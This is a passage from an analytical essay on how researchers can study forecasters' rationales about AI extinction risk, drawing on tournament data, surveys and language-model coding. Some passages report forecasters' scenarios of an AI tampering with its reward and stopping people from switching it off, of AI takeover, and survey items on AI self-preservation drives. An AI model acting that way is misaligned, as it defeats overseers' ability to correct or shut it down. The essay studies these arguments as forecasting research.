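They agree on 20 + 62 = 82 passages, or 82%. Most of this agreement is on passages that have nothing to do with suddenness, and two people who marked passages at random would also agree on many of those.

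Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It starts from the agreement one would expect if Ruth and Omar had each marked passages as often as they did, but at random. Ruth marks 30% and Omar 28%, so they would both mark a passage 0.30 × 0.28 = 8.4% of the time. They would both leave one unmarked 0.70 × 0.72 = 50.4% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, 58.8%. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

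κ = (0.82 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) = 0.232 / 0.412 ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. One common convention describes values between 0.41 and 0.60 as moderate, though the cut-offs are arbitrary. The effect of the disagreement on the final count is more informative. Ruth marked 30 passages and Omar marked 28, but only 20 of these were the same. Depending on how they settle the other 18, the final count could be anything from 20 to 38, so nobody could say yet whether this category was more common than one with 33 passages.

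Percentage agreement alone is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose that for some other argument Ruth and Omar both mark one passage, each marks nine that the other doesn't, and they both leave 81 unmarked. They again agree on 82%. But each marks 10% of the passages, so the agreement expected by chance is also 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and kappa is zero. Many of the more unusual arguments in the XPT, such as the worry that rival AI systems might wipe out humans while fighting each other, would probably be rare too. Researchers should therefore report kappa for every category, not just an average.

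When kappa is low, Ruth and Omar should look at what their 18 disagreements have in common rather than discuss each disputed passage until one of them gives in. If most of Ruth's ten extra passages resemble team 338's, the researchers could split the category in two, with one code for passages that give a reason to expect sudden emergence and another for passages that assume it. They would then have to code a fresh sample, since Ruth and Omar already know the answers for this one.

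### Comparing high and low forecasters

An argument can be common without explaining why people disagree. LEAP's panelists each give their own forecast and reasons, so researchers can sort the rationales by forecast and compare the arguments of high and low forecasters.

Suppose researchers compare the rationales of the 50 people with the highest forecasts of extinction and the 50 with the lowest. Rapid recent progress in AI comes up in 35 of the high forecasters' rationales and 33 of the low forecasters', while remote survivors come up in 6 and 28. Recent progress is mentioned twice as often overall, but both groups cite it about equally often. A researcher looking for a crux should start with the argument about remote survivors, because it separates the two groups.

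This method works best when forecasts are far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which summarises the survey LEAP ran in November and December 2025, has an example. Forecasters estimated what share of hard programming problems on the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark the best AI systems would solve by the end of 2030. The median expert said 33%, while the top quarter of superforecasters said at least 60%. It would be useful to know which arguments only that top quarter cited.

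Sorting by forecast misses disagreements between people who give the same number. In the same survey, the median expert expected recent entrants to the workforce to remain at about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies, well below the 15% of 2019 and 2023. Some panelists thought AI tools would replace junior staff and others pointed to the wider economy, but they would all end up in the "low" group. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that panelists' rationales differ deeply even where they expect similar effects. Its summary attributes views to "some forecasters" and "others" without giving counts, so it is hard to tell whether half the panel held a view or only a few people did.

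The comparison can't show that an argument caused anyone's forecast either. Karger and colleagues find it plausible that XPT forecasters looked for support for what they already thought. If people do this, low forecasters will cite remote survivors because their forecasts are low. A high forecaster who doesn't mention remote survivors may never have considered them, or may have decided that an AI could easily reach them. The survey would have to ask everyone about the argument directly to distinguish these possibilities.

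### Taking arguments apart with language models

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to find where people on opposite sides of the AI debate contradict each other. They released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. Their texts were interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, which often covers AI.

At each stage, two models (DeepSeek and Claude) did the work independently, and a third (GPT-4.1) compared their answers and made the final decision. The models began by summarising what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. They then identified the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one, and sorted the premises into five types. In the debate about extinction, these might look as follows:

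- Factual: two million people live in the Sahara.
- Forecast: somebody will build a superintelligent AI by 2100.
- Causal: an AI that expects people to switch it off will try to stop them.
- Definitional: a world with 4,000 survivors counts as extinct.
- Evaluative: human extinction would be terrible.

The models also added premises that a guest had left unstated but that the argument needed. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and the rest neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions in each of the 9,182 pairs. The models classed 82% of the pairs as incompatible. They then searched for the incompatible premises behind each conflict, and classed a divergence as a "root" if it didn't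 depend on another one.

Causal premises made up 40.1% of the roots but only 28.6% of all premises, and forecasts made up 25.7% of the roots but 10.7% of all premises. Factual and evaluative premises were less common among the roots (19.0% and 11.1%) than among all premises (38.6% and 16.6%). Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two sides disagree mostly about how AI will develop and what it will cause, and much less about present facts or values.

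I think the part about facts needs some caution. Two premises count as a divergence only if they make incompatible claims about the same thing. If an optimist talks about the history of jet engines and a pessimist talks about software bugs, they can't contradict each other on either subject, whether or not they would agree. So factual divergences might be rare because the guests cited different facts.

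One of the paper's examples also shows how much the results depend on individual classification decisions. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, thinks developers will be able to add safeguards as AI gradually improves. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. The models identified seven divergences between the two men and classed three as roots: whether AI will advance gradually, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies here. In the last two, the models set different claims by LeCun against the same premise from Yampolskiy, that existential risks allow no second chance. If LeCun and Yampolskiy settled that point, both divergences might disappear, so one could reasonably count two roots instead of three. The models also labelled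 Yampolskiy's premise as factual, though it could also be classed as a forecast or as part of the definition of an existential risk.

A single pessimistic conclusion can appear in up to 87 pairs, so the results are less secure than the large number of pairs might suggest. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling conclusions instead of pairs when they estimated their uncertainty. This gave the excess of causal roots, 11.5 percentage points, a 95% interval of 6.4 to 16.9. It is also reassuring that the models evidently didn't give every debate the same labels. Forecasts made up nearly half of the roots in the debate about AI and jobs, but only about a tenth in the debate about AI and human relationships.

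The main limitation for studying forecasts is that podcast guests don't attach a probability to each conclusion. An "optimist" in this analysis could put the chance of extinction at 5% or at one in a million. The guests were also speaking to a large audience, and the host chose them.

### When to trust a model's codes

Language models can read all of the text. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 330 hours to read the XPT's text once. A coder who spent five minutes comparing each of Koçak and colleagues' 9,182 pairs would need about 765 hours, and a second coder would need the same again. Researchers can also publish the exact instructions they gave a model, as Koçak and colleagues did, whereas human coders rely partly on habits they can't write down.

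The models added at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Evaluative premises were the most likely to be unstated (42.5%), so an analysis of explicit text alone would have missed many of them. But an unfinished argument often has more than one plausible completion. If a forecaster writes only that many people live in remote places, the missing premise could be that an AI couldn't find them all or that it wouldn't bother to. Team 339 stressed the enormous resources that a search would take, while team 343 stressed the lack of any incentive. If a model adds the wrong premise, it attributes an argument to the forecaster that they didn't make, and the result looks just as coherent as the correct version.

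Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students check the models' work. The students first extracted arguments from 30 summaries themselves, then reviewed the arguments that the models had extracted from the same summaries. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning, and they reported arguments that the models had missed. In June 2026, after improvements, they accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models rarely make things up. But the students were judging finished answers, and people are more likely to accept an answer than to produce the same one themselves, so the 98% acceptance rate isn't comparable to agreement between independent coders like Ruth and Omar. The students also worked from summaries that the models had written, so they couldn't have noticed anything missing from the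 summaries. They checked only the extraction of arguments, not the later comparison of pairs, which produced the main findings.

Agreement between models is even weaker evidence, because models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes. Koçak and colleagues also warn that they tuned their instructions to their own models and interviews, and that anyone who applies the method elsewhere will have to tune them again. The same applies to models that score how people reason instead of what they argue, as with the sixty Explanation Quality Markers that appeared in June 2026.

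Researchers who want to use a model to categorize the arguments in rationales should first have two people code a few hundred passages without seeing the model's answers. They can then calculate kappa for every category, both between the two people and between each person and the model. If the model agrees with each person about as well as the two people agree with each other, it is probably good enough to count arguments in the whole collection.

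The model may still not be good enough to compare high and low forecasters, because it could make more mistakes with one group than with the other. In Koçak and colleagues' interviews, pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises behind them than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47). Suppose that high forecasters likewise explain an argument at length while low forecasters mention it briefly, and that the model detects 90% of the long versions but only 60% of the brief ones. If 30 out of 100 people in each group make the argument, the model will find it in 27 of the high forecasters' rationales and 18 of the low forecasters'. The researchers would report a large difference between the groups where none exists, so they need to check the model's errors in each group separately.

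## What the rationales say about AI and extinction

### Whether advanced AI arrives in time

The XPT teams extrapolated from different parts of much the same history when forecasting whether anyone would build advanced AI this century. Team 341 recognised this in a passage quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up on AI timelines. Some members were projecting forward from the impressive models of the past year or two. Others took the "long view", noting that people had been making over-optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years.

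On AI progress, team 339 saw "no clear signs of it slowing down anytime soon". Someone on team 344 listed four recent systems, including the language model PaLM and the programming system AlphaCode, and argued that ten years earlier most researchers would have thought such abilities very unlikely by 2022. Team 343 noted that the language model GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic, though nobody had programmed it to, and expected larger models to gain more unplanned abilities. Members of team 337 noted that 2100 was 78 years away, and thought that even a fraction of the growth in data processing over the previous 78 years would advance AI greatly.

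The sceptics doubted that the trend would continue. Team 337 called current AI research "a dead end for AGI," and team 340 expected at least one "paradigm-shift" whose timing nobody could predict. Team 343 added that earlier methods had also improved quickly before they reached their limits. An S-shaped curve looks exponential in its first half, so a forecaster can't tell from the trend when it will flatten. Team 341 cited a calculation that spending on AI, if it kept growing at the same rate, would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could afford. It also expected sabotage by hostile states, protesters, cryptocurrency miners and others to slow AI down.

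Both sides cited the record of past predictions. Team 336 noted that "previous bold claims on impending AGI", such as those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had failed. Team 343 wrote that AI in specific domains was "often ahead of expert predictions". Both can be right, because enthusiasts may predict AGI too early while forecasters underestimate how well AI will score on tests a year later. Team 343 also warned that success in specific domains "is not the same as AGI". The tournament's early questions have since resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute has reported evidence on some of these arguments.

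Metaculus forecasts also divided the teams. Team 341 noted that the site's forecast for the arrival of AGI had moved 15 years closer in recent months, to 2042, and that some members wanted to defer to a community with "a solid track record of accuracy". But the team as a whole probably thought the Metaculus crowd was underestimating how hard it is for one system to master several tasks. Team 337 cited an argument that Metaculus is too optimistic about technology in general. This disagreement is about how much to trust Metaculus, and a forecaster could settle it without learning anything about AI.

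Forecasters' reasons don't always match their numbers. One argument from team 344 supported forecasts of a 55% chance by 2030 and a 100% chance by 2050 that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. But the same argument included the possibility that a non-AI disaster would set humanity back by years or decades and prevent this from happening by 2050 or later, which a 100% forecast rules out.

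### Whether it could kill on that scale

Teams that gave higher forecasts suggested many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Team 336 mentioned a "super pathogen" that an AI might release by accident or on purpose. Team 337 thought that control of supply chains would be enough to do great harm, given the disruption during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also thought that overconfident armed forces might adopt AI they didn't understand. Team 341 wrote a short story about a military computer virus that secretly improves itself and then starts a nuclear war on May 1, using the parades as cover. Team 340 pointed out that AI well short of AGI could still cause a disaster if people used it in war, food supply or finance.

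A long list of mechanisms raises the probability of extinction less than it may seem to, because the same obstacle can block all of them. Suppose there are five independent ways for an AI to kill most people, each with a 1% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is about 4.9%. If nine out of ten such disasters would leave more than 5,000 people alive, the chance of extinction is about 0.5%, and a sixth mechanism would add less than 0.1 percentage points. The sceptics could therefore accept most of the list and still give a low forecast.

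Some forecasters also argued that people would fight back. Team 336 described the preparations an AI would need to make, such as taking over mining and robot manufacturing, and noted that the United States has forces "throughout the world, underwater, and even to a limited capacity in space". Team 342 thought AI might make it easier to develop countermeasures to biological weapons, though vaccines would take time to produce. Team 338 recorded the opposing view that AGI could invent "technologies not currently contemplated". This is a fair objection to anyone who has ruled out only today's weapons, but forecasters can't use it to choose between 1% and 20%, because they can't examine technologies that haven't been thought of yet.

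### Whether it would want to, and whether people could stop it

"It is unlikely that all AIs would have ill intent," wrote team 337. The team also asked why an AI would confine itself to Earth when there are far more resources in space. (An AI would start on Earth, though, and might use a good deal of it before leaving.)

The more worried teams mostly described dangers that require no ill intent. An AI expert on team 341 gave the most detailed argument, about an AI trained to maximise a numerical reward. Tampering with the reward may be easier for the AI than doing the task. People who noticed would want to reprogram it or switch it off. An AI that anticipated this could protect its reward only by stopping them, which the expert thought would probably be catastrophic. Team 338 imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, "without concern for the effects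 on organisms". Saying that AI won't be malicious doesn't answer either argument. A better reply would be that developers won't build systems that pursue a single goal so relentlessly, which is a claim about alignment.

On alignment, the optimists expected safety research to grow. Team 339 reasoned that the field was already a "hot topic", and that forecasters tend to underestimate defences when they have no base rate. Team 337's optimists hoped that some AI systems would keep others in check. On the other side, Team 344 cited one of the few pieces of data, a tournament on the website Hypermind in which forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The team called this an "isolated, but illustrative" example, and a single benchmark is limited evidence. Team 337 added that people might discount the threat because it is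 strange.

Team 336 worried that developers might unexpectedly reach AGI just by "quadrupling a model size", leaving society unprepared, and that developers might not get many attempts at making it safe. Someone on team 338 guessed that 5 to 15 more orders of magnitude of computing power, or equivalent improvements in algorithms, would produce AI that could speed up its own development. That range, from a hundred thousand to a quadrillion times as much computing power, is compatible with very different timelines.

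The teams contradicted each other most directly on nuclear weapons. Team 344 saw no reason to give an AI access to them, because nuclear warfare involves built-in delays and faster decisions would bring "no benefit". Team 338 recorded the claim that armed forces are looking for ways to respond more quickly to a suspected attack and may therefore bring AI into the decision. The teams could have investigated this disagreement in 2022, because it is about what military planners want. It would have made a better crux than team 338's argument that "A human will always be kept in the loop", which is a prediction about everyone who will ever operate such a system.

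### The evidence they used

The quotations in Hadshar's write-up and its companion on timelines include several kinds of evidence, most of which appear on both sides.

| Kind of evidence | For a higher forecast | For a lower forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Trends | 78 years of growth in data processing (337) | Earlier AI methods improved quickly, then stalled (343) |
| Past predictions | AI in specific domains has beaten forecasts (343) | Kurzweil's claims about AGI failed (336) |
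| Expert authority | People who have studied AI timelines expect AGI fairly soon (341) | Some experts think current methods have fundamental limits (342) |
| Base rates | | Disasters on this scale are very rare (341) |
| Scenarios | A computer virus starts a nuclear war (341) | An AI doesn't bother to search jungle villages (339) |
| Analogies | An AI might see people as ants (337) | People don't exterminate raccoons (343) |

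The base rate depends on what forecasters count. If they treat AI as a new technology, the base rate is the share of past technologies that have killed a tenth of humanity, which is zero. A forecaster who thinks AI is more like a new and cleverer species could instead count the animal species that humans have driven to extinction and get a much more worrying answer. The sceptics needed to explain why AI should be compared with past technologies, because quoting the base rate doesn't justify that comparison.

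The rationales rarely cite direct evidence about how AI systems behave. For instance, Hadshar quotes no team that cited an experiment on whether AI systems resist shutdown, though several teams relied on a prediction that they would or wouldn't. The quoted passages also hardly ever give probabilities for the separate steps of an argument. Team 338 worried about an AI that removes oxygen, for example, but no quoted passage gives a probability for this.

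### How the 5,000-survivor threshold lowered the forecasts

The XPT defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, which gave forecasters a reason to assign low probabilities to extinction from almost any disaster. Team 344 estimated that uncontacted tribes alone number about ten thousand people, twice the threshold, and team 342 wrote that "a single uncontacted tribe" could save humanity from the worst possible bioweapon. Team 343 argued that an AI at war with its human rivals would have no more reason to hunt down tribes in Papua New Guinea than people have to exterminate raccoons.

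The raccoon argument works against an AI that kills people because they threaten it, but not against team 338's AI that removes the oxygen, which would also kill people in Papua New Guinea. Team 339 considered an AI that uses up everything for some trivial goal, as in the "paperclip maximizer" thought experiment, but argued that it wouldn't search every small island for people to use as raw material. This assumes the AI would leave the islands themselves alone, but using them up would also kill the people living there.

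Dividing each median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the share of catastrophes the group expected to end in extinction.

| By 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, domain experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
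| Causes outside human control, superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but about a fifth as likely to cause extinction. If they had used the same ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk for AI as for nuclear weapons, their AI extinction forecast would have been about 0.04% instead of 0.38%. Although the rationales repeatedly mention survivors in remote places, the superforecasters evidently gave them much less weight for AI than for nuclear war. This makes sense if they thought an AI, unlike a nuclear explosion, could keep looking for survivors.

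The extinction threshold also explains little of the disagreement between the two groups. The experts' forecast is 7.9 times the superforecasters' for extinction and still 5.6 times theirs for catastrophe, where the survival of remote tribes doesn't matter.

Metaculus used a different threshold. Hadshar lists its community's forecasts as a 3.99% chance that an AI failure would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 1.9% chance that one would kill more than 95%. The larger disaster was thus about half as likely as the smaller one, while the equivalent ratio for the XPT's superforecasters was 18%. With 8 billion people, a 95% loss would leave 400 million alive, so whether people in the Sahara or on islands survive hardly affects the answer. Different people answered the two sets of questions, but the ratios differ in the direction one would expect if the threshold matters.

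The XPT's questions also left out harms other than mass death, such as humanity's loss of control over its future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up with 11 AI sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. On a question covering major falls in population, very low well-being and extinction over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The question broadened the outcome and extended the deadline, so it's unclear which change brought the groups' forecasts closer together. The XPT's rationales on extinction alone wouldn't lead a reader to expect a forecast as high as 30% from sceptics on this broader question.

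The superforecasters gave low forecasts but did not dismiss the risk from AI. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### How much timelines explain

Many of the superforecasters' reasons concern timing. After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, FRI surveyed the groups to see whether they still disagreed when they assumed that AGI will arrive. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. It also asked about transformative AI, which it defined as a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. Hadshar compares the answers with the respondents' tournament forecasts, so the first row differs from the headline medians.

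| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI (tournament) | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The ratio falls from about 9 to 6 if we assume AGI, and to 3 if we assume transformative AI. How much of the disagreement timelines explain also depends on how likely each group thought these events were and what it expected if they didn't happen, so the fall from 9 to 3 doesn't establish that timelines explain up to two-thirds of it.

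The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, while domain experts put it at 20%. If we treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs, scenarios with AGI by 2070 contribute 0.13 × 1% = 0.13% to the superforecaster's original risk of 0.225%. The remaining 0.095% implies a risk of about 0.11% if AGI doesn't arrive by 2070. The same calculation for the expert gives 0.20 × 6% = 1.2%, with 0.8% remaining, which implies a risk of 1% if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

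If the superforecaster adopts the expert's timeline and changes nothing else, the forecast becomes 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.11%, or about 0.29%. The expert's 2% is still seven times as high. If the superforecaster instead keeps the 13% timeline but adopts the expert's estimates of the risk in each case, the forecast rises to 0.13 × 6% + 0.87 × 1%, or 1.65%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI would be.

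Transformative AI gives nearly the same result, despite the lower ratio of 3. Superforecasters thought it had a 3.8% chance of arriving by 2070, and experts 15%. Adopting the experts' 15% would raise the superforecasters' risk estimate only to about 0.31%. The groups' risk estimates are closer in worlds where transformative AI arrives by 2070, but neither group thought such worlds very likely. Most of the experts' 2% risk came from worlds where it doesn't arrive by then, which is possible because AI might transform the economy after 2070, or kill everyone before producing a year of 15% economic growth.

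The tournament's other questions on timing also suggest that timelines explain little of the disagreement about extinction risk. The median superforecaster gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, and the median domain expert gave 87%, though only five domain experts answered. That difference is too small to account on its own for an eightfold difference in the groups' forecasts of extinction risk.

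There are several reasons to treat these calculations as rough:

- Medians don't multiply like one person's beliefs. Suppose three people give AGI chances of 10%, 20% and 90%, and give extinction chances of 6%, 1% and 30% if it arrives. The medians multiply to 1.2%, but the median of the three products is 0.6%.
- Only 21 to 23 domain experts answered, so a few people could have moved their medians considerably.
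- The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey's wording was simply "human extinction". In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction from all causes by 2100 a 1% chance. Read literally, their 1% given AGI might be no increase at all, though many respondents probably assumed the question was about AI.
- FRI paid nobody for accuracy in the later survey, and ChatGPT came out while it was running.

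The forecasts for 2200 suggest that the two groups also disagreed about how quickly extinction would follow AGI. Extending the deadline from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' forecast, from 1% to 3%, but raises the experts' only from 6% to 7%. The experts seem to have thought that if AGI was going to kill everyone, it would probably do so within a few decades, while the superforecasters put two-thirds of the risk after 2100. This difference could partly reflect when each group expected AGI to arrive, since "by 2070" covers both 2030 and 2069, and an earlier arrival leaves more time for disaster before 2100. The calculations above would miss that part of the disagreement. The difference could also reflect teams' arguments about logistics and human resistance, which suggest that an attempt to kill everyone would be slow.

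### Where superforecasters doubted Carlsmith's argument

A report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divides the argument for existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 into six premises. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment's superforecasters did the same, which gave them a more structured way to say what they doubted. They made their final round of updates in May 2023.

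| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This escalates until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
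| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a combined probability of 42% compared with his 21%, but far more optimistic about the last three, at 0.5% compared with his 25%. These superforecasters therefore gave low forecasts because they expected people to contain the damage, not because they thought advanced AI was far away or alignment was easy.

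This fits the XPT calculation, in which adopting the experts' timelines made little difference. It also fits the XPT arguments about armed forces and human resistance better than those about dead ends in AI research. Remote tribes matter much less for disempowerment, since an AI could take power from nearly all of humanity without finding everyone. Yet the superforecasters gave disempowerment only a 5% chance after assuming a misaligned AI that had done a trillion dollars of damage, so their doubts about AI takeover can't have come only from the 5,000-survivor threshold.

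The sixth premise is partly a question about values, and the XPT had nothing comparable. In September 2022, before the group discussion, 21 superforecasters reviewed the report individually, and Good Judgment published 17 of the reviews. Their answers on the sixth premise ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Someone who answers 0.1% may expect the AI systems to treat people well, or may think a future without human control could still be good. Koçak and colleagues found few basic disagreements about values among podcast guests, but such disagreements seem to emerge when people are asked directly whether an outcome would be catastrophic.

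The overall forecasts don't always follow from the premises. The superforecasters' medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall forecast was 1%. Part of this gap may be deliberate, because the survey included a warning that multiplying many steps can produce a number that is too low. Other cases look more like mistakes. One reviewer's answers multiply to about 0.4%, but their overall forecast was 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, but their overall forecast was 5%. Both reviewers gave the same figure for disempowerment as for their overall forecast, so they may have misread one of the questions.

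The medians for the premises in the September reviews multiply to 0.9%, while the overall median was 0.3%. By May, the product had fallen to 0.2% and the overall median had risen to 1%. More superforecasters had joined by then, so this doesn't show that individuals changed their minds in opposite directions. But researchers would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the group had become more worried, depending on whether they had only the premises or only the overall forecast.

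Good Judgment's superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, three times the 13% in FRI's survey a few months earlier. If AGI arrived, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically limit humanity's future by 2200. FRI's superforecasters had given 3% for extinction alone. The definitions and the groups differ, but superforecasters could apparently give much shorter timelines and still put the risk far below the forecasts of the people most worried about AI.

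### Which disagreements recur among AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field used the language model Claude to extract the most common objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, then turned them into nine statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements correspond fairly closely to XPT questions.

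| Statement | XPT question | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | Arrival in time | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | Arrival in time | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | Incentives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | Incentives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
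| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Human control | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Of these five points, safety researchers and the others disagree most about the off switch, and hardly at all about whether AIs will try to preserve themselves. Many academics seem to accept that an advanced AI might resist being switched off, but are less sure that it would succeed. Good Judgment's superforecasters similarly thought misaligned AI was fairly likely but expected people to contain it.

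The sample is weak. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. All of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to the nearest hundredth, so there were probably only seven of them. The academics' averages are more reliable and are close to the middle of the scale on most of these statements.

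Timing divides the groups more in this survey than in the XPT calculation, but the survey's statement about timing combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities. Two people who both expect AGI in 2060 could disagree about whether that is too far away to worry about. The statement about existing methods is easier to interpret, and only 27% of respondents agreed with it. One wrote that "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!", and XPT team 337 had similarly called current research a dead end.

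The argument about remote survivors isn't among the nine statements. The interviews behind them were about AI risk in general and had no rule that humanity escaped extinction if 5,000 people survived. This is further evidence that the argument was prominent in the XPT because of how the organisers defined extinction. Some of Field's respondents thought the real danger was unethical corporations, or slow harms such as inequality and fake news. XPT teams mentioned corporations mostly as a reason why somebody might build a dangerous AI, since a slow increase in inequality wouldn't have counted as a catastrophe under the tournament's rules.

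Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn such terms. The correlation between knowing another term, "instrumental convergence", and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The XPT's superforecasters also had months to read the opposing arguments, and their forecasts stayed low.

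## Testing whether rationales changed anyone's forecast

Forecasts by the XPT superforecasters may have stayed low because the case for higher ones was weak, because the superforecasters read little of it, or because it raised some forecasts that other arguments then lowered. Comparing the starting and final medians can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have to connect particular texts to particular updates.

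### What a proper test needs

A proper test needs each reader's forecast just before and just after reading, a record of which rationale they read, and a comparison group that didn't read it. Without the comparison group, a change caused by something else, such as the release of an impressive AI model during the study, could be mistaken for an effect of the rationale. Forecasters may also change their numbers to conform. Someone at 0.1% who sees that most teammates are near 1% may go to 0.5% without finding any of their reasons convincing.

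Regression to the mean is easier to miss. Suppose every forecaster wavers between 1% and 5% and gives each answer half the time. Researchers label those who first say 5% "concerned" and those who first say 1% "sceptical". When they ask again, half of each group says 1% and half says 5%. Both groups then average 3%, so the gap of four percentage points between them disappears even though nobody has read a rationale.

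Random assignment deals with all of these problems. Suppose 300 forecasters have a median forecast of 0.4%. Researchers tell a randomly chosen third nothing, tell another third only that the experts' median is 3%, and give the rest that median and a rationale about how an AI could reach isolated populations. A week later, the three groups' medians are 0.45%, 0.7% and 0.9%. Of the third group's rise, 0.05 percentage points come from news and second thoughts, 0.25 from seeing the experts' median, and 0.2 from the rationale. Asking everyone again after a month would show whether the effect lasted.

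Researchers could instead ask readers to rate how much each rationale helped them update their forecast. This is easier, but readers may find a rationale helpful because it supports the forecast they already had, and people don't always know what changed their minds. Ratings would be most useful alongside the recorded forecasts, so that researchers could check whether the rationales people rate as helpful are the ones that change their forecasts.

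### How much persuasion the gap would take

The gap between the two XPT medians for extinction from AI by 2100 looks small, at 0.38% against 3%. In terms of evidence it is fairly large. A probability of 0.38% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 262, and 3% to odds of about 1 to 32. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the new evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't:

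likelihood ratio = (0.03 / 0.97) / (0.0038 / 0.9962) ≈ 8.1

A superforecaster at the median should therefore adopt the experts' figure only after seeing evidence that is about eight times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction by 2100 as if it isn't. Three pieces of evidence, each twice as likely in the first case, would be enough, provided they are independent and don't all come from one source. An expert would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to come down to 0.38%.

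Most arguments in a rationale change how far a reader trusts a whole account of how AI will develop, so they aren't quite evidence in this sense. Suppose a superforecaster thinks the risk is 10% if a pessimistic account is right and 0.08% otherwise, and gives that account a 3% chance of being right. The overall forecast is then about 0.38%. To raise the overall forecast to 3%, the superforecaster would have to give the account about a 29% chance of being right, which requires a likelihood ratio of more than 13.

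A single argument could still raise a low forecast substantially if it refuted an assumption the forecast depended on. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of catastrophe from AI and a 0.38% chance of extinction. A superforecaster with those forecasts who became certain that nobody would survive such a catastrophe should raise the extinction forecast to 2.13%, most of the way to the experts' 3%. Experts who were also convinced would have to raise theirs to 12%, so the groups would still disagree. But the argument about remote survivors is specific enough that a good reply should visibly change forecasts, and researchers could look for that change.

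### What happened in the XPT

Anyone testing whether rationales changed forecasts would be looking for rare events. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the tournament's original report, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the course of the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute found that few of the most active participants changed their minds either, which suggests that lack of effort was not the main obstacle to convergence.

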